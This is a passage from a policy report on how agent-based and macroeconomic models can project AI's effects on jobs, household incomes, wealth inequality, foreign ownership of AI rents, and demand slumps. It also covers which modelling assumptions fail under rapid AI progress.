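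The strongest evidence that AI affects employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Meng and Chen describe the August 2026 revision of a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. Using US payroll records up to June 2026, the study finds a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and part of it predates generative AI. When they adjust for differences between firms, the decline becomes statistically visible in 2024, which fits AI better than an earlier date would.

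In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker studies industries instead of occupations. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12.4% relative to less exposed ones by mid-2025. Hiring slowed right after the release of ChatGPT, and the pattern appears in most sectors, not just technology. But Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, and one test suggests some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

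Two further findings count against a simple AI explanation. In Denmark, the decline in young people's employment is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. In the US, young workers in the exposed groups suffered similar relative declines in employment during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. Whenever employers become cautious, they may stop recruiting for office jobs before other jobs.

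AI probably has some effect on junior hiring, but the evidence leaves its size very uncertain. The network model, however, cannot show an occupation that shrinks when employers don't replace people who retire and 22-year-olds look for work elsewhere. Its workforce is fixed, with no school leavers or retirements, and its employers cut staff partly by dismissing people.

### Joining the network to a macroeconomic model

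In the network model, the modeller decides how many jobs each occupation will have. A macroeconomic model could calculate this number from what firms produce. If industry $s$ plans output $\hat{Y}_s$ and needs $\ell_{os}$ workers of occupation $o$ per unit of output, the target becomes

$$d_o^{\dagger}(t)=\sum_s \ell_{os}(t)\,\hat{Y}_s(t)$$

AI lowers $\ell_{os}$ for accountants in all industries at once. The joined model would then run in a loop:

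1. Firms plan their output, which gives the target for each occupation.
2. Where an occupation is above its target, firms first leave vacancies unfilled and then dismiss workers in that occupation, instead of choosing from all their staff at random.
3. Unemployed people apply along the links of the network, and school leavers apply alongside them.
4. Firms offer less pay in occupations with many applicants per vacancy. The modeller can compare the resulting wage losses with Fan's estimates.
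5. Households spend according to their new incomes, which changes what firms plan to produce in the next quarter.

The last step drops the assumption that the number of jobs is constant, so waiters could also lose their jobs if accountants spend a long time looking for work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulated a fall in total demand and found that it displaced more workers in every occupation, but they had to impose the fall from outside the model.

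A model with one agent per 1,000 people would have far too few agents to estimate where unemployed dispatchers go. Britain's roughly 34 million workers would become 34,000 agents, or about 73 per occupation if there are 464 occupations. With 5% unemployment, about four agents in each occupation would be looking for work. The network model's equations for average flows are reliable for workforces of at least 1.4 million, so a modeller could solve them with the real number of workers in each occupation and use the resulting probabilities to decide which agents move. Britain would also need its own network, because the published one is based on American job changes.

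No published assessment of AI appears to have joined an occupational network model to a macroeconomic model. In 2021, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues listed wages, geography and feedback from the production network as further work. INET Oxford worked on both occupational network studies and on the macroeconomic model, so much of the expertise is in one place. A joined model could be tested against the recent record. Given AI use up to 2026, it should produce a fall in the hiring of young office workers without a wave of layoffs.

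## Projecting who gains and who loses income

Whether a household becomes poorer depends on more than whether its members' occupations shrink. A displaced accountant may own shares that rise in value, while an electrician who stays in work may face higher mortgage payments. AI can affect a household's finances through five channels, and the published Oxford model covers some of them better than others.

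| Channel | Published Oxford model | Record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Included, but pay does not follow productivity | Earnings in the European household survey |
| Job loss | Included | Labour status and industry in the survey |
| Prices | Same inflation for every product | Input-output table; no household record |
| Returns on wealth | Fixed return on financial assets | Deposits, property, debts and pooled financial assets in the survey |
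| Taxes and benefits | Included, with flat tax rates | Social transfers in the survey; tax rates from the OECD |

The tax rules favour shareholders because Wiese and colleagues apply one income tax rate to all wages and rents but leave income from financial assets out of their revenue formula. Social transfers other than unemployment benefit grow in line with forecast GDP, so households that live on them automatically receive more in a boom. A real government would have to decide to raise these transfers.

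### Three households

Suppose AI lowers pay in cognitive jobs by 5%, raises pay in the trades by 5% and raises income from shares by 15%. It also makes a fifth of non-housing purchases 10% cheaper, while an investment boom pushes mortgage rates up by one percentage point. Everyone pays 20% income tax.

A renter in a cognitive job earns £40,000 and spends £18,000 on things other than housing. A tradesperson earns and spends the same but has a £160,000 mortgage. A retired shareholder receives a fixed pension of £15,000 and £20,000 from shares, and spends £25,000.

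| Change per year | Renter | Tradesperson | Retired shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tax | −£1,600 | +£1,600 | – |
| Share income after tax | – | – | +£2,400 |
| Cheaper purchases | +£360 | +£360 | +£500 |
| Mortgage interest | – | −£1,600 | – |
| Total | −£1,240 | +£360 | +£2,900 |
| Further loss from six months without work | −£12,800 | – | – |

The last row includes an assumed benefit of £1,200 a quarter. Being out of work for six months costs the renter ten times as much as the other changes combined. The tradesperson's pay rise goes almost entirely to the bank.

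The published Oxford model would miss most of this table, because only its job losses and interest rates respond to AI.

The renter's pay could also fall much further than 5%. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can fully replace earn only what the AI costs, so their pay falls whenever the AI gets cheaper. Workers who make the final goods keep a constant share of a growing GDP.

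### Returns on machines and rent on AI

Wealth is distributed much less equally than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one household has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and predicts that income from AI will be more concentrated than income from other capital.

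Who owns the technology can matter as much as what it does. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compares two scenarios. In the first, automation mainly harms low-skilled workers, makes old equipment obsolete and benefits few owners, and household consumption falls. In the second, productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader, and consumption rises. Because the scenarios differ in several ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership. Bayraktar places the current US economy near the boundary between the two.

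*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives the most detailed agent-based treatment of ownership. The model simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods while robots take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. It separates two kinds of income that most models combine.

The return on machines is what owners earn from robots and computing hardware. Anyone can buy more of these, so competition pushes the return down. The rent on AI is what the owner of a trained AI model charges above the cost of running it. If an AI company charges £100 for work that costs £75 in computing and labour, the other £25 is rent. Rivals cannot easily copy the trained model, so the rent can last.

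Guided by the profit margins of dominant US companies, Wossnig assumes that the rent is a quarter of the value added by the cognitive half of the economy, or about 13% of total output. Competition from freely available AI models could make the rent much smaller, while growing market power could double it.

### Foreign ownership

In the British version of the model, an American or Chinese company owns the AI and collects the rent as a licence fee. British firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporation tax raises almost nothing from it. The foreign owner uses the money to buy British companies and eventually holds about 69% of the country's capital.

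That figure depends on the basic model having no trade in goods, which means the owner can only spend the rent on British assets. When Wossnig lets the owner take all the rent home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but British output ends up about 30% lower because less money goes into domestic investment.

The table compares taxes on the foreign-owned AI economy.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Wealth Gini | Foreign-owned capital |
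|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0.0 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, shared among residents | 4.0 | 0.506 | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect but does not tax the rent. Taxing the licence fee reduces inequality most because every resident receives an equal payment. But existing tax treaties usually cap taxes on such fees well below 30%, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. The owner can also book the fee in a low-tax country, which cuts tax revenue from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output when the full set of taxes is in place.

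### Why owning and renting AI lead to different answers

If the owners live in the country, the rent stays there and the wealth Gini is about 0.60, compared with about 0.54 if they live abroad. The country that rents its AI from abroad looks more equal only because its statistics exclude the people who gain most. Analysts should therefore report the income that leaves the country alongside any measure of inequality.

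The taxes that would work also differ between the two countries. The United States can tax the wealth of AI owners because they live there. Because the owners live outside Britain, it needs to tax AI revenue earned in Britain or the licence fee instead. Britain could also encourage competition from free AI models, which would reduce the rent from AI and the foreign owners' purchases but leave the Treasury with little to tax.

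In practice, some of the rent comes back to Britain. A retired British shareholder with a global investment fund, for example, owns a small part of several American AI companies. The European household survey gives the value of people's shares but not which companies issued them, so a modeller would have to estimate how much of the rent returns and who receives it.

A wealth tax has much larger effects in an earlier version of the model, which has no separate AI rent. In that version, the wealth Gini is 0.63 with no government and 0.58 with an income tax that funds a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. A 2% wealth tax reduces it to 0.15. The tax transfers shares to the state without lowering their price, and Wossnig treats the result as an upper bound. In the version with domestic AI owners, a 5% wealth tax lowers the Gini only from about 0.60 to 0.54. A wealth tax plausibly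 reduces wealth inequality, but the size of the effect depends too much on the version of the model to guide a choice of tax rate.

### What drives the inequality results

Wossnig ran the model about 1,150 times with different parameter values to find out which ones affect the wealth Gini $G$ under a wealth tax. The total Sobol index of parameter $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid \text{all parameters except } i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

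This index is the share of the variation that would remain, on average, if all the other parameters were known. It is 0.61 for how much returns on wealth differ between households and 0.24 for how long those differences last. It is only about 0.05 each for tax avoidance and emigration, although a repeat of the analysis gave values near 0.13.

Inequality in the model thus depends mostly on some people persistently earning more on their savings than others. Without taxes, raising the standard deviation of returns from 3 to 7 percentage points raises the Gini coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75 and the wealth share of the richest 1% from 12% to 39%. The Oxford model leaves this mechanism out because it gives every household the same return on financial assets.

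But Wossnig's households do not come from a survey.

| Feature | Source |
|---|---|
| Starting wealth | Theoretical distribution with a Gini of about 0.6 |
| Differences in returns | Random process, with its size and persistence based on Norwegian household records |
| Tax avoidance | Estimates from Switzerland |
| Size of the AI rent | Assumption guided by US company margins |
| Spread of automation | Imposed path |

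The simulated people have skills and wealth but no region, mortgage or detailed occupation. They cannot borrow, so the model cannot represent the tradesperson in the earlier example. It is useful for comparing taxes on a foreign-owned rent, while the Oxford approach is better for finding out which kinds of household lose. A combined model would start with households from survey data, give them different returns and add a separate owner of the AI.

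### How displacement could reduce spending

Wossnig also assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can. This rules out the outcome that worries many economists, in which displaced workers spend less, firms sell less and more people lose their jobs. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) rules it out too, by assuming that wages adjust until everyone has work.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, allow for it. Their equilibrium model has workers, who spend everything they earn, and a richer tenth of the population, who own the capital and save much of their income. If $J$ is capital's share of income and $Y$ is output, then

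$$Y=(1-J)Y+C_K+I$$

where $C_K$ is the owners' consumption and $I$ is investment. Subtracting the workers' spending from both sides gives $JY=C_K+I$. Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, constant. Owners' consumption and investment then depend only on capital income $JY$, which settles at its old level. If AI raises $J$ from 0.40 to 0.43, output has to fall:

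$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}}=\frac{0.40}{0.43}\approx 0.93$$

In Fornaro and Wolf's example, output falls by 7%, although the same technology would raise it by 10% at full employment. Workers' income falls by about 12%, while owners' income does not change. The model's production formula implies that employment falls by about 13%. Fornaro and Wolf chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and do not predict such a slump.

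Firms may keep replacing workers with AI even if they foresee that this will reduce demand for their products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives an example in which replacing a worker who earns £100 with AI that costs £30 saves the firm £70, before the cost of integrating the AI. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the remaining £70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses £35 of sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the firm that automates bears only £3.50 of that loss.

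A basic income would support the displaced worker but would not change the firm's incentive to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on automation, which in this example would be £31.50 per replaced worker. Their model has no central bank that could restore spending, which makes the case for the tax look stronger than it is.

### When policy can prevent a slump

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the slump becomes a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. Firms invest heavily in the new technology, and workers eventually consume more than before because output grows by more than enough to offset the fall in their share of it. This outcome depends on two conditions.

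Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank therefore has to accept some inflation at first, or unemployment will rise for a while.

Interest rates must also have room to fall. The investment boom pushes them up at first, but once it ends, weak spending by workers means the economy needs lower rates than before AI. If rates were already close to zero, the central bank cannot cut them enough.

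Governments can help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a tax on capital owners finances the subsidy, which moves income to people who spend a larger share of it. The subsidy also lowers firms' costs, which reduces inflation. A country that rents its AI would find the subsidy harder to finance this way, because many of the owners live abroad.

### The case that new demand makes up the loss

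Optimists reply that firms invest the money they save, pay it to their owners or pass it on as lower prices, and that each of these creates demand for someone's work.

Lower prices help workers most when customers respond strongly to them. In the simulated labour market of *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand responds weakly to lower prices, and by almost nothing when it responds strongly. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy in which formal businesses use imported AI. If consumers readily switch from informal sellers to these businesses, cheaper AI creates formal jobs from the first quarter.

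The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that found no effect of AI on total employment in Denmark or the United States, although 46% of American workers were using AI by mid-2025, up from 30% about half a year earlier. These findings are weak evidence about a future in which AI takes over far more work.

A lasting slump therefore looks avoidable if governments and central banks respond. The risk is greater in countries that rent AI from abroad, because much of the investment in AI and the spending by its owners happens elsewhere. Such a country would need to export more to make up for the lost demand.

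### Which mechanisms an agent-based model can represent

Agent-based models can represent most of both arguments, but the published Oxford model covers the pessimistic one much better.

| Mechanism | Possible in an agent-based model | Published Oxford model |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers spend less | Yes | Yes |
| Owners spend part of the profits | Yes, if firms pay dividends | No |
| Firms invest in AI | Yes, with an adoption rule or imposed path | Only if imposed |
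| Lower costs reduce prices and raise sales | Yes | No |
| Lower interest rates raise spending | Yes | Barely |
| New products and occupations appear | Only if the modeller specifies them | No |

In the Oxford model, the central bank reacts to growth but not to unemployment, so it might raise rates if AI increased output while people lost their jobs. A rate cut would do little anyway, because the household spending rule does not include interest rates. An employment subsidy would not increase hiring either, because firms base staff numbers on their production targets and ignore labour costs.

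These omissions bias the model towards predicting a slump, while its assumption that displaced workers can take any job straight away biases it the other way. Modellers would need to correct both before using the model to judge the debate.

### Reporting the results

A group's average loss may not match what anyone in the group loses. If one in ten renters like the one above lost six months of work, those renters would lose £14,040 each and the rest £1,240 each, an average of £2,520. An assessment should therefore report how many people lose income and how much they lose, as well as the average for each group.

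- **Income.** Analysts should group people by their income in the baseline. If they use income after the shock, well-paid people who lose their jobs fall into the lowest group, and the results wrongly suggest that the poor lost most.
- **Wealth.** Analysts should report it together with income. The renter and the retired shareholder have similar incomes, but one loses and the other gains.
- **Age.** Results by age would separate young people looking for a first job from older workers and pensioners.
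- **Region.** The Oxford model's household data include the country but no region within it. For Britain, modellers would have to take regions from the national surveys and add local job markets, because a national labour market would let a displaced worker in Sunderland take a job in London without moving.

Each figure also needs a range. Let $\Delta_{g,p,r}$ be the change in average income for group $g$ in population draw $p$ and simulation run $r$. Its variance has two parts:

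$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_g)=\operatorname{Var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}_r[\Delta_{g,p,r}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_p\big(\operatorname{Var}_r[\Delta_{g,p,r}]\big)$$

Projected income gains and losses vary between simulations, partly because of which households happen to be in the simulated population and partly because of chance events during a run. Analysts can estimate how much each source contributes by generating 20 populations and running the model 50 times on each.

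Neither part covers uncertainty about the assumptions, which needs a separate range. Wossnig's estimate of foreign ownership varied by at most about 0.2 percentage points across 16 repeated runs, but changing how much of the rent the owner takes home as goods moved it by about 70 percentage points.

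## Which assumptions hold for frontier AI and which fail

An assessment of frontier AI (the most capable current models and their successors) depends mainly on its assumptions. Six assumptions of the Oxford approach are reasonable for a carbon budget, but some of them fail for AI.

### A path that the economy cannot change

Imposing a decarbonisation path on the model is tolerable because Parliament has set the target in law. If a recession delays heat pump installations, ministers can raise the subsidy to bring emissions back towards the legal limit.

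AI has no such endpoint, and the economy affects how it develops. AI companies pay for computing power out of revenue and borrowed money, so their progress would slow in a slump among their customers and speed up in a boom. Governments may restrict AI if unemployment rises. AI also helps to develop better AI, so each advance can speed up later ones.

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that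 faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the acceleration is much clearer once unreleased models are included, so a modeller who extrapolates from released models alone could set the path too low.

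The table converts these figures into years of progress at the pace seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers the 3.25 years from October 2026 to the start of 2030.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Years of earlier progress by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 |
| 1.4 times | 4.6 |
| 2 times | 6.5 |
| 2.9 times | 9.4 |
| 2 times at first, then doubling every year | 25 |

The last row illustrates what happens if the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, considers a steeper case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Nobody knows how quickly progress on well-defined tasks turns into progress on ordinary office work, so these figures cannot go straight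 into an economic model. But they show how wrong a path chosen in 2026 could be by 2030.

Regulation and company policy could slow AI development, but calls for restraint do not guarantee a slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI development accelerated while its chief executive was calling for slower development.

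### Two models with feedback

*GATE* (Erdil and colleagues, 2025), a model of the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, includes the feedback through investment. Part of world output pays for chips, data centres and research into hardware and software. This spending increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The share of tasks that AI can do, $f$, rises with the effective compute $C$ that goes into training the largest model:

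$$f=f_0+(1-f_0)\,\frac{\log (C/C_0)}{\log (T/C_0)}$$

Here $f_0$ is the share of tasks AI can do at the starting level of effective compute, $C_0$, and $T$ is the effective compute needed to automate everything. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and full automation takes 100,000 times as much effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 18 percentage points to the share. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute, which automates more tasks. Adjustment costs and limits on energy slow this loop.

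In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to benefit a single representative household. This planner invests more in research than real companies would, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Users can switch on a correction for this, and another that makes investors more cautious because they are unsure whether automation will level off. But the 2025 release does not let AI automate research, so it leaves out the feedback that METR measured.

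Korinek and colleagues include AI's use in research, and find that it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three of their scenarios. The effect is small because new ideas add up slowly and research still needs physical work such as running experiments. They say this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

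The small effect is compatible with METR's finding, because Korinek and colleagues calculate how much AI adds to the general stock of ideas while holding AI's own path fixed, whereas METR measured how fast AI improves. In Korinek and colleagues' framework, faster AI research would appear as a steeper path, such as a move from the substantial scenario to the extreme one. For an assessment that ends in 2030, the speed of AI development therefore matters much more than AI's contribution to other research.

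The failure is easy to spot in an agent-based run, because simulated customers go bankrupt while AI use keeps rising on schedule, or unemployment passes 10% and no government reacts.

How to model AI capability depends on the country. Britain produces about 3% of world output, so a British recession would hardly affect the revenue of American AI companies. A modeller of the UK can therefore take AI capability as given and let British firms decide when to adopt it, for instance when the savings would repay the installation cost within two years. In a model of the United States, capability also has to respond to the economy. The modeller could take a capability path from a model such as *GATE*, run the agent-based model, and compare the simulated income of AI suppliers with the income that the path requires. If the simulated income is too low, the modeller lowers the path and reruns the model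 until the two incomes match.

### Behaviour estimated on past decades

Spending rules from ordinary years are a fair guide to how a family choosing a heat pump will behave, because the decision is of a familiar kind and the extra investment in the UK pathway is only about 1% of GDP. There is no similar record of how people behave when they expect AI to take over their profession, so the Lucas critique applies in a severe form.

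When this happens, the output of a model with fixed rules still looks smooth and plausible, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A modeller can check for it by counting how many agents face conditions outside the range of the data used to estimate the rules, such as a second year without work in a formerly secure profession. If many do, their simulated behaviour is a guess.

Two teams have replaced fixed rules with more flexible behaviour. *Economic World Model* trains neural networks on 2014 to 2018 records from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same households several times. A network predicts what a household will do next from its characteristics, its previous spending or working hours, and changes in its circumstances. The networks were tested on records from 2020 to 2024.

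The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and that of working hours by 78.0%. But people who did no paid work made up 24.1% of the real sample and only 7.0% of the predictions. The networks were much worse at predicting how individual households change. Their typical error was 88% of the error from always guessing the average change for spending, and 94% for hours, so they explained about 22% of the variation in spending changes and 11% in hours changes.

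These weaknesses matter for AI because assessing its economic effects largely means predicting how households respond to losing work. Among households whose income fell, the median predicted cut in spending was more than twice the actual one. A model with this error would overstate how much job losses reduce demand.

The test period included the pandemic, which none of the training years resembled. The complete model missed the fall in output in 2020. When the researchers imposed an 8% cut in working hours for that year, its predictions moved in the right direction and showed a recovery in 2021, with output growing by 5.2% against an actual 6.1%. Predicted consumption grew by 3.1%, little more than a third of the actual rebound. Overall, the results are encouraging for a short shock of known size.

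The pandemic test is weaker evidence about AI, because only the households in the model learn from data. Wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, and one representative firm stands for all employers. In the test, the cut in hours made labour scarce and raised real wages by about 4%. AI that replaces workers would instead reduce the demand for labour and tend to lower their wages, a case the test did not cover.

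Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, instead use a language model to make workers' decisions. They created 1,000 simulated Chinese workers from official statistics and assigned each an occupation type and a level of AI exposure. Every simulated year, the language model is given a short description of each employed worker and picks one of four actions: learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work. Fixed rules set the consequences. For example, successful training raises pay by 21%, and a highly exposed worker who stays put loses 25% of their pay.

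Over five years, the average wage of the top tenth rose from 5.27 to 7.66 times that of the bottom tenth. With three other language models, the ratio was between 8.78 and 9.82. Hu and colleagues also repeated the simulation 30 times with and without AI, and with random choices in place of the language model's.

| Who chooses | Wage ratio with AI | Wage ratio without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
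| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

With random choices, AI does not widen the gap. The widening comes from how the language model responds to the descriptions, which contain lines such as "You're worried but not yet panicking", so the researchers supplied part of the reaction themselves. Replacing one language model with another also changed the ratio by up to 2.2, more than twice the 0.9 that AI added. Hu and colleagues present their results as evidence about mechanisms, not as a forecast.

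An even bigger problem is that the model has no firms or vacancies, so workers can move to any job the language model selects, subject to a few fixed probabilities. The number in highly exposed jobs falls from 180 to one in five years, with no employers to raise pay to keep them. When the researchers offered low-paid workers a training subsidy in the simulation, at least 93% of those eligible took it up every year. They did not compare such choices with real workers' behaviour, so a government could not rely on that figure to budget for a scheme.

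No one has yet shown that either method can predict behaviour in conditions unlike the past. Learned rules are the better choice for modelling ordinary spending, because the modeller can test them on thousands of households. Language models are useful for suggesting responses that the modeller had not thought of, but the modeller then needs to test those responses on real people.

A more dependable solution is to keep updating the model. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe data assimilation, which uses real data to estimate how individual agents' variables change over time. With new payroll and spending records each quarter, a modeller could notice that translators have begun to save more and revise the rule for other occupations exposed to AI. The update would always come after the first people had changed their behaviour, but it might come before most of the others did.

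### A fixed list of industries and occupations

A decarbonised Britain needs more electricians and fewer gas engineers, and occupational statistics already cover both jobs. Where the categories are too broad, modellers can split them, as Catalano and colleagues did with the energy industry.

AI may create products and jobs that an agent-based model's existing categories don't cover. In the model, displaced workers compete for the old jobs and households spend any extra income on the old products. Unemployment may then stay high simply because the model has no new kinds of jobs for people to take. *GATE* has the same limitation, because its list of tasks never changes.

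A modeller can add an industry for new kinds of work, but would have to guess its size, pay and entry requirements. It is more useful to calculate how many people the industry would have to employ to reverse a rise in unemployment. If unemployment in Britain rose by about eight percentage points, as in the extreme American scenario, the industry would have to employ roughly 2.8 million. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible within the period, and the modeller can check which displaced workers would have the skills to apply.

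### People as the only workers

A model in which only people supply labour is suitable for studying a carbon budget, because people still install heat pumps and build wind farms. Such a model can also represent modest uses of AI by raising each worker's output, but this stops working once firms can rent AI that does whole jobs.

Suppose a firm needs 100 units of output, of which six employees make 60 and AI makes 40 almost unaided. The Oxford model would represent this as six people who each make 16.7 units. If orders rose to 150, the simulated firm would hire three more people, whereas the real firm could keep the same six and rent more AI. The model would therefore overstate hiring in a boom. It would also predict that a fully automated firm produces nothing, because it multiplies output per worker by a workforce of zero.

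*GATE* avoids this by adding AI labour to human labour:

$$Y=A\left(\int_0^{f}(L_i+N_i)^{\rho}\,di+\int_f^1 L_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha-\mu}{\rho}}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

$L_i$ is the human labour on task $i$ and $N_i$ is the AI labour. The first integral covers the share $f$ of tasks that AI can do, and only people can do the rest. $K$ is capital, $F$ is inputs in fixed supply, such as land, and $A$ is a constant productivity level. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set the importance of $K$ and $F$, and $\rho$ determines how easily one task can replace another. While $f$ is below 1, the tasks that still need people can hold back the whole economy. As $f$ approaches 1, an economy can build more labour the way it builds machines.

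An agent-based model could use a simple version for each firm:

$$H_f=h\,n_f+a\,N_f$$

where $H_f$ is the most its workforce can make, $n_f$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of employees and rented AI workers, and $h$ and $a$ are their outputs. The firm needs a rule for choosing between them by cost, and the total number of AI workers must not exceed what the available data centres can run. The rent goes to the AI supplier, so this repair also requires a rule for dividends.

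### One round of decisions per quarter

Quarterly time steps are easily short enough for modelling a carbon budget, because boilers last for well over a decade. They also suit most of the labour market under AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the share of all labour tasks that AI does rises from about 1% to 30% over 14 quarters, an average of about two percentage points per quarter. The rise is steeper towards the end, but firms still need months to reorganise work on that scale.

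Financial markets can react within days. If investors decided that AI had made a large group of borrowers unable to repay their loans, banks could stop lending long before the next simulated quarter. Automated firms could also change their prices and orders many times in three months, while the simulated firms plan only once a quarter. In the published sequence of steps, hiring always comes before credit, so a freeze in lending cannot affect jobs until the following quarter.

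Modellers can test whether this matters by running the model with monthly steps and comparing the results, but they first have to convert every speed in the rules. The Austrian weight of 0.53 means that 53% of a firm's labour shortage remains after a quarter. The monthly equivalent is $0.53^{1/3}$, or 0.81. If modellers left it at 0.53, only 15% of the shortage would remain after three months, and the simulated firms would appear to adapt far too quickly. If the results still differ a lot after conversion, the shorter step is the better choice, although most official data for calibrating it are quarterly.

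### The rest of the world as one agent

A model of a British carbon budget can reasonably use a single foreign agent that buys exports and sells imports, because the policy is mostly domestic and the path can include the main foreign influence, the world price of technology.

Foreign countries differ in how their role in AI affects Britain. Some are home to the leading AI companies and receive the economic rents, while others mainly compete with British firms or buy from them. Suppose a country's exports of professional services are worth 8% of GDP, and foreign clients replace a quarter of them with AI. The country loses exports worth 2% of GDP even if none of its own firms have adopted AI. A model misses this loss if it represents the rest of the world as a single agent whose demand doesn't respond to AI.

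The failure would show up in the foreign accounts. Payments for AI leave the country every quarter, and the foreign agent never spends or invests the money it accumulates. Exports also keep growing, even though the same technology is supposed to disrupt every trading partner.

Modelling three foreign agents would remove most of the problem: countries that supply AI, countries that compete in services, and everyone else. The AI suppliers need a balance sheet and a rule for spending their income, because Wossnig's results changed so much with that choice. The modeller also has to impose a consistent scenario on all three. For example, if AI raises American output by a third, American demand for British goods should probably rise too.

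### Does rapid change favour agent-based models?

Modellers argue that data-driven agent-based models are most useful when change is fast. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona point out that these models can follow an economy through transient states and sudden events such as the pandemic. Layoffs of analysts, missed mortgage payments and more cautious bank lending can affect one another for years before wages and prices settle.

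Sceptics reply that the data help least when change is rapid. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona acknowledge that people in an equilibrium model at least revise their choices when their circumstances change. *Economic World Model* describes further obstacles to learning an economy's behaviour from data. Economic relationships shift as policies and institutions change, effects can take years to appear, and few datasets show households, firms and markets responding to the same event.

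The model's accounting remains valid however fast AI advances. A household without wages still owes its mortgage, and the bank still bears the loss if the household defaults. The starting data on debts and savings also remain informative for a while, but the behavioural rules become less reliable as the economy moves further from past conditions. Rapid change therefore makes the method more useful for the first year or two after a shock and less reliable after that.

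### Matching the tool to the scale of change

If AI brings modest change, all six assumptions are tolerable once the modeller has added occupations and corrected the rules for pay, prices and dividends. The main difficulty is then telling a small effect from random variation between runs. A rise in unemployment of a tenth of a percentage point is only 34 agents in a simulated British workforce of 34,000. Modellers can reduce this noise by using the same starting population and sequence of random numbers in each pair of runs with and without AI, as in *Economic World Model*.

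An agent-based model could add most under substantial change. The effects are large enough to measure, and many households would face situations that have some precedent, such as an industry in decline. If the modeller lets adoption respond to the economy, splits up the rest of the world and allows firms to rent AI labour, results for the first two or three years would be useful, especially for comparing policies. The projected level of GDP in 2030 would still depend mostly on the part of the path that the modeller imposes.

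Under extreme change, the assumptions about the path, the behavioural rules, the list of jobs and the role of human labour all fail together. An agent-based model is then useful as a stress test, in which the modeller imposes a sudden loss of work on today's households and banks and tracks the flow of money for about a year. A projection to 2030 from the same model would mostly reflect guesses.

| Scale of change | Questions for an agent-based model | Other questions and a suitable tool |
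|---|---|---|
| Modest | Which households lose income? How well do taxes and benefits protect them? | Long-run pay by occupation: an equilibrium model of occupational choice |
| Substantial | Do job losses reduce spending and cause defaults? Which policy limits the damage in the first two or three years? | Average wages and the labour share: a task-based model such as that of Korinek and colleagues |
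| Extreme | How long do savings last? Which lenders get into trouble first? How much emergency support do households need? | Investment and growth: a model with AI labour and feedback, such as *GATE* |

Modest change looks less likely given METR's findings, although slow adoption by firms could still produce it. A government that can run only one exercise should therefore prepare for substantial change and use the same simulated population for a one-year stress test of the extreme case.
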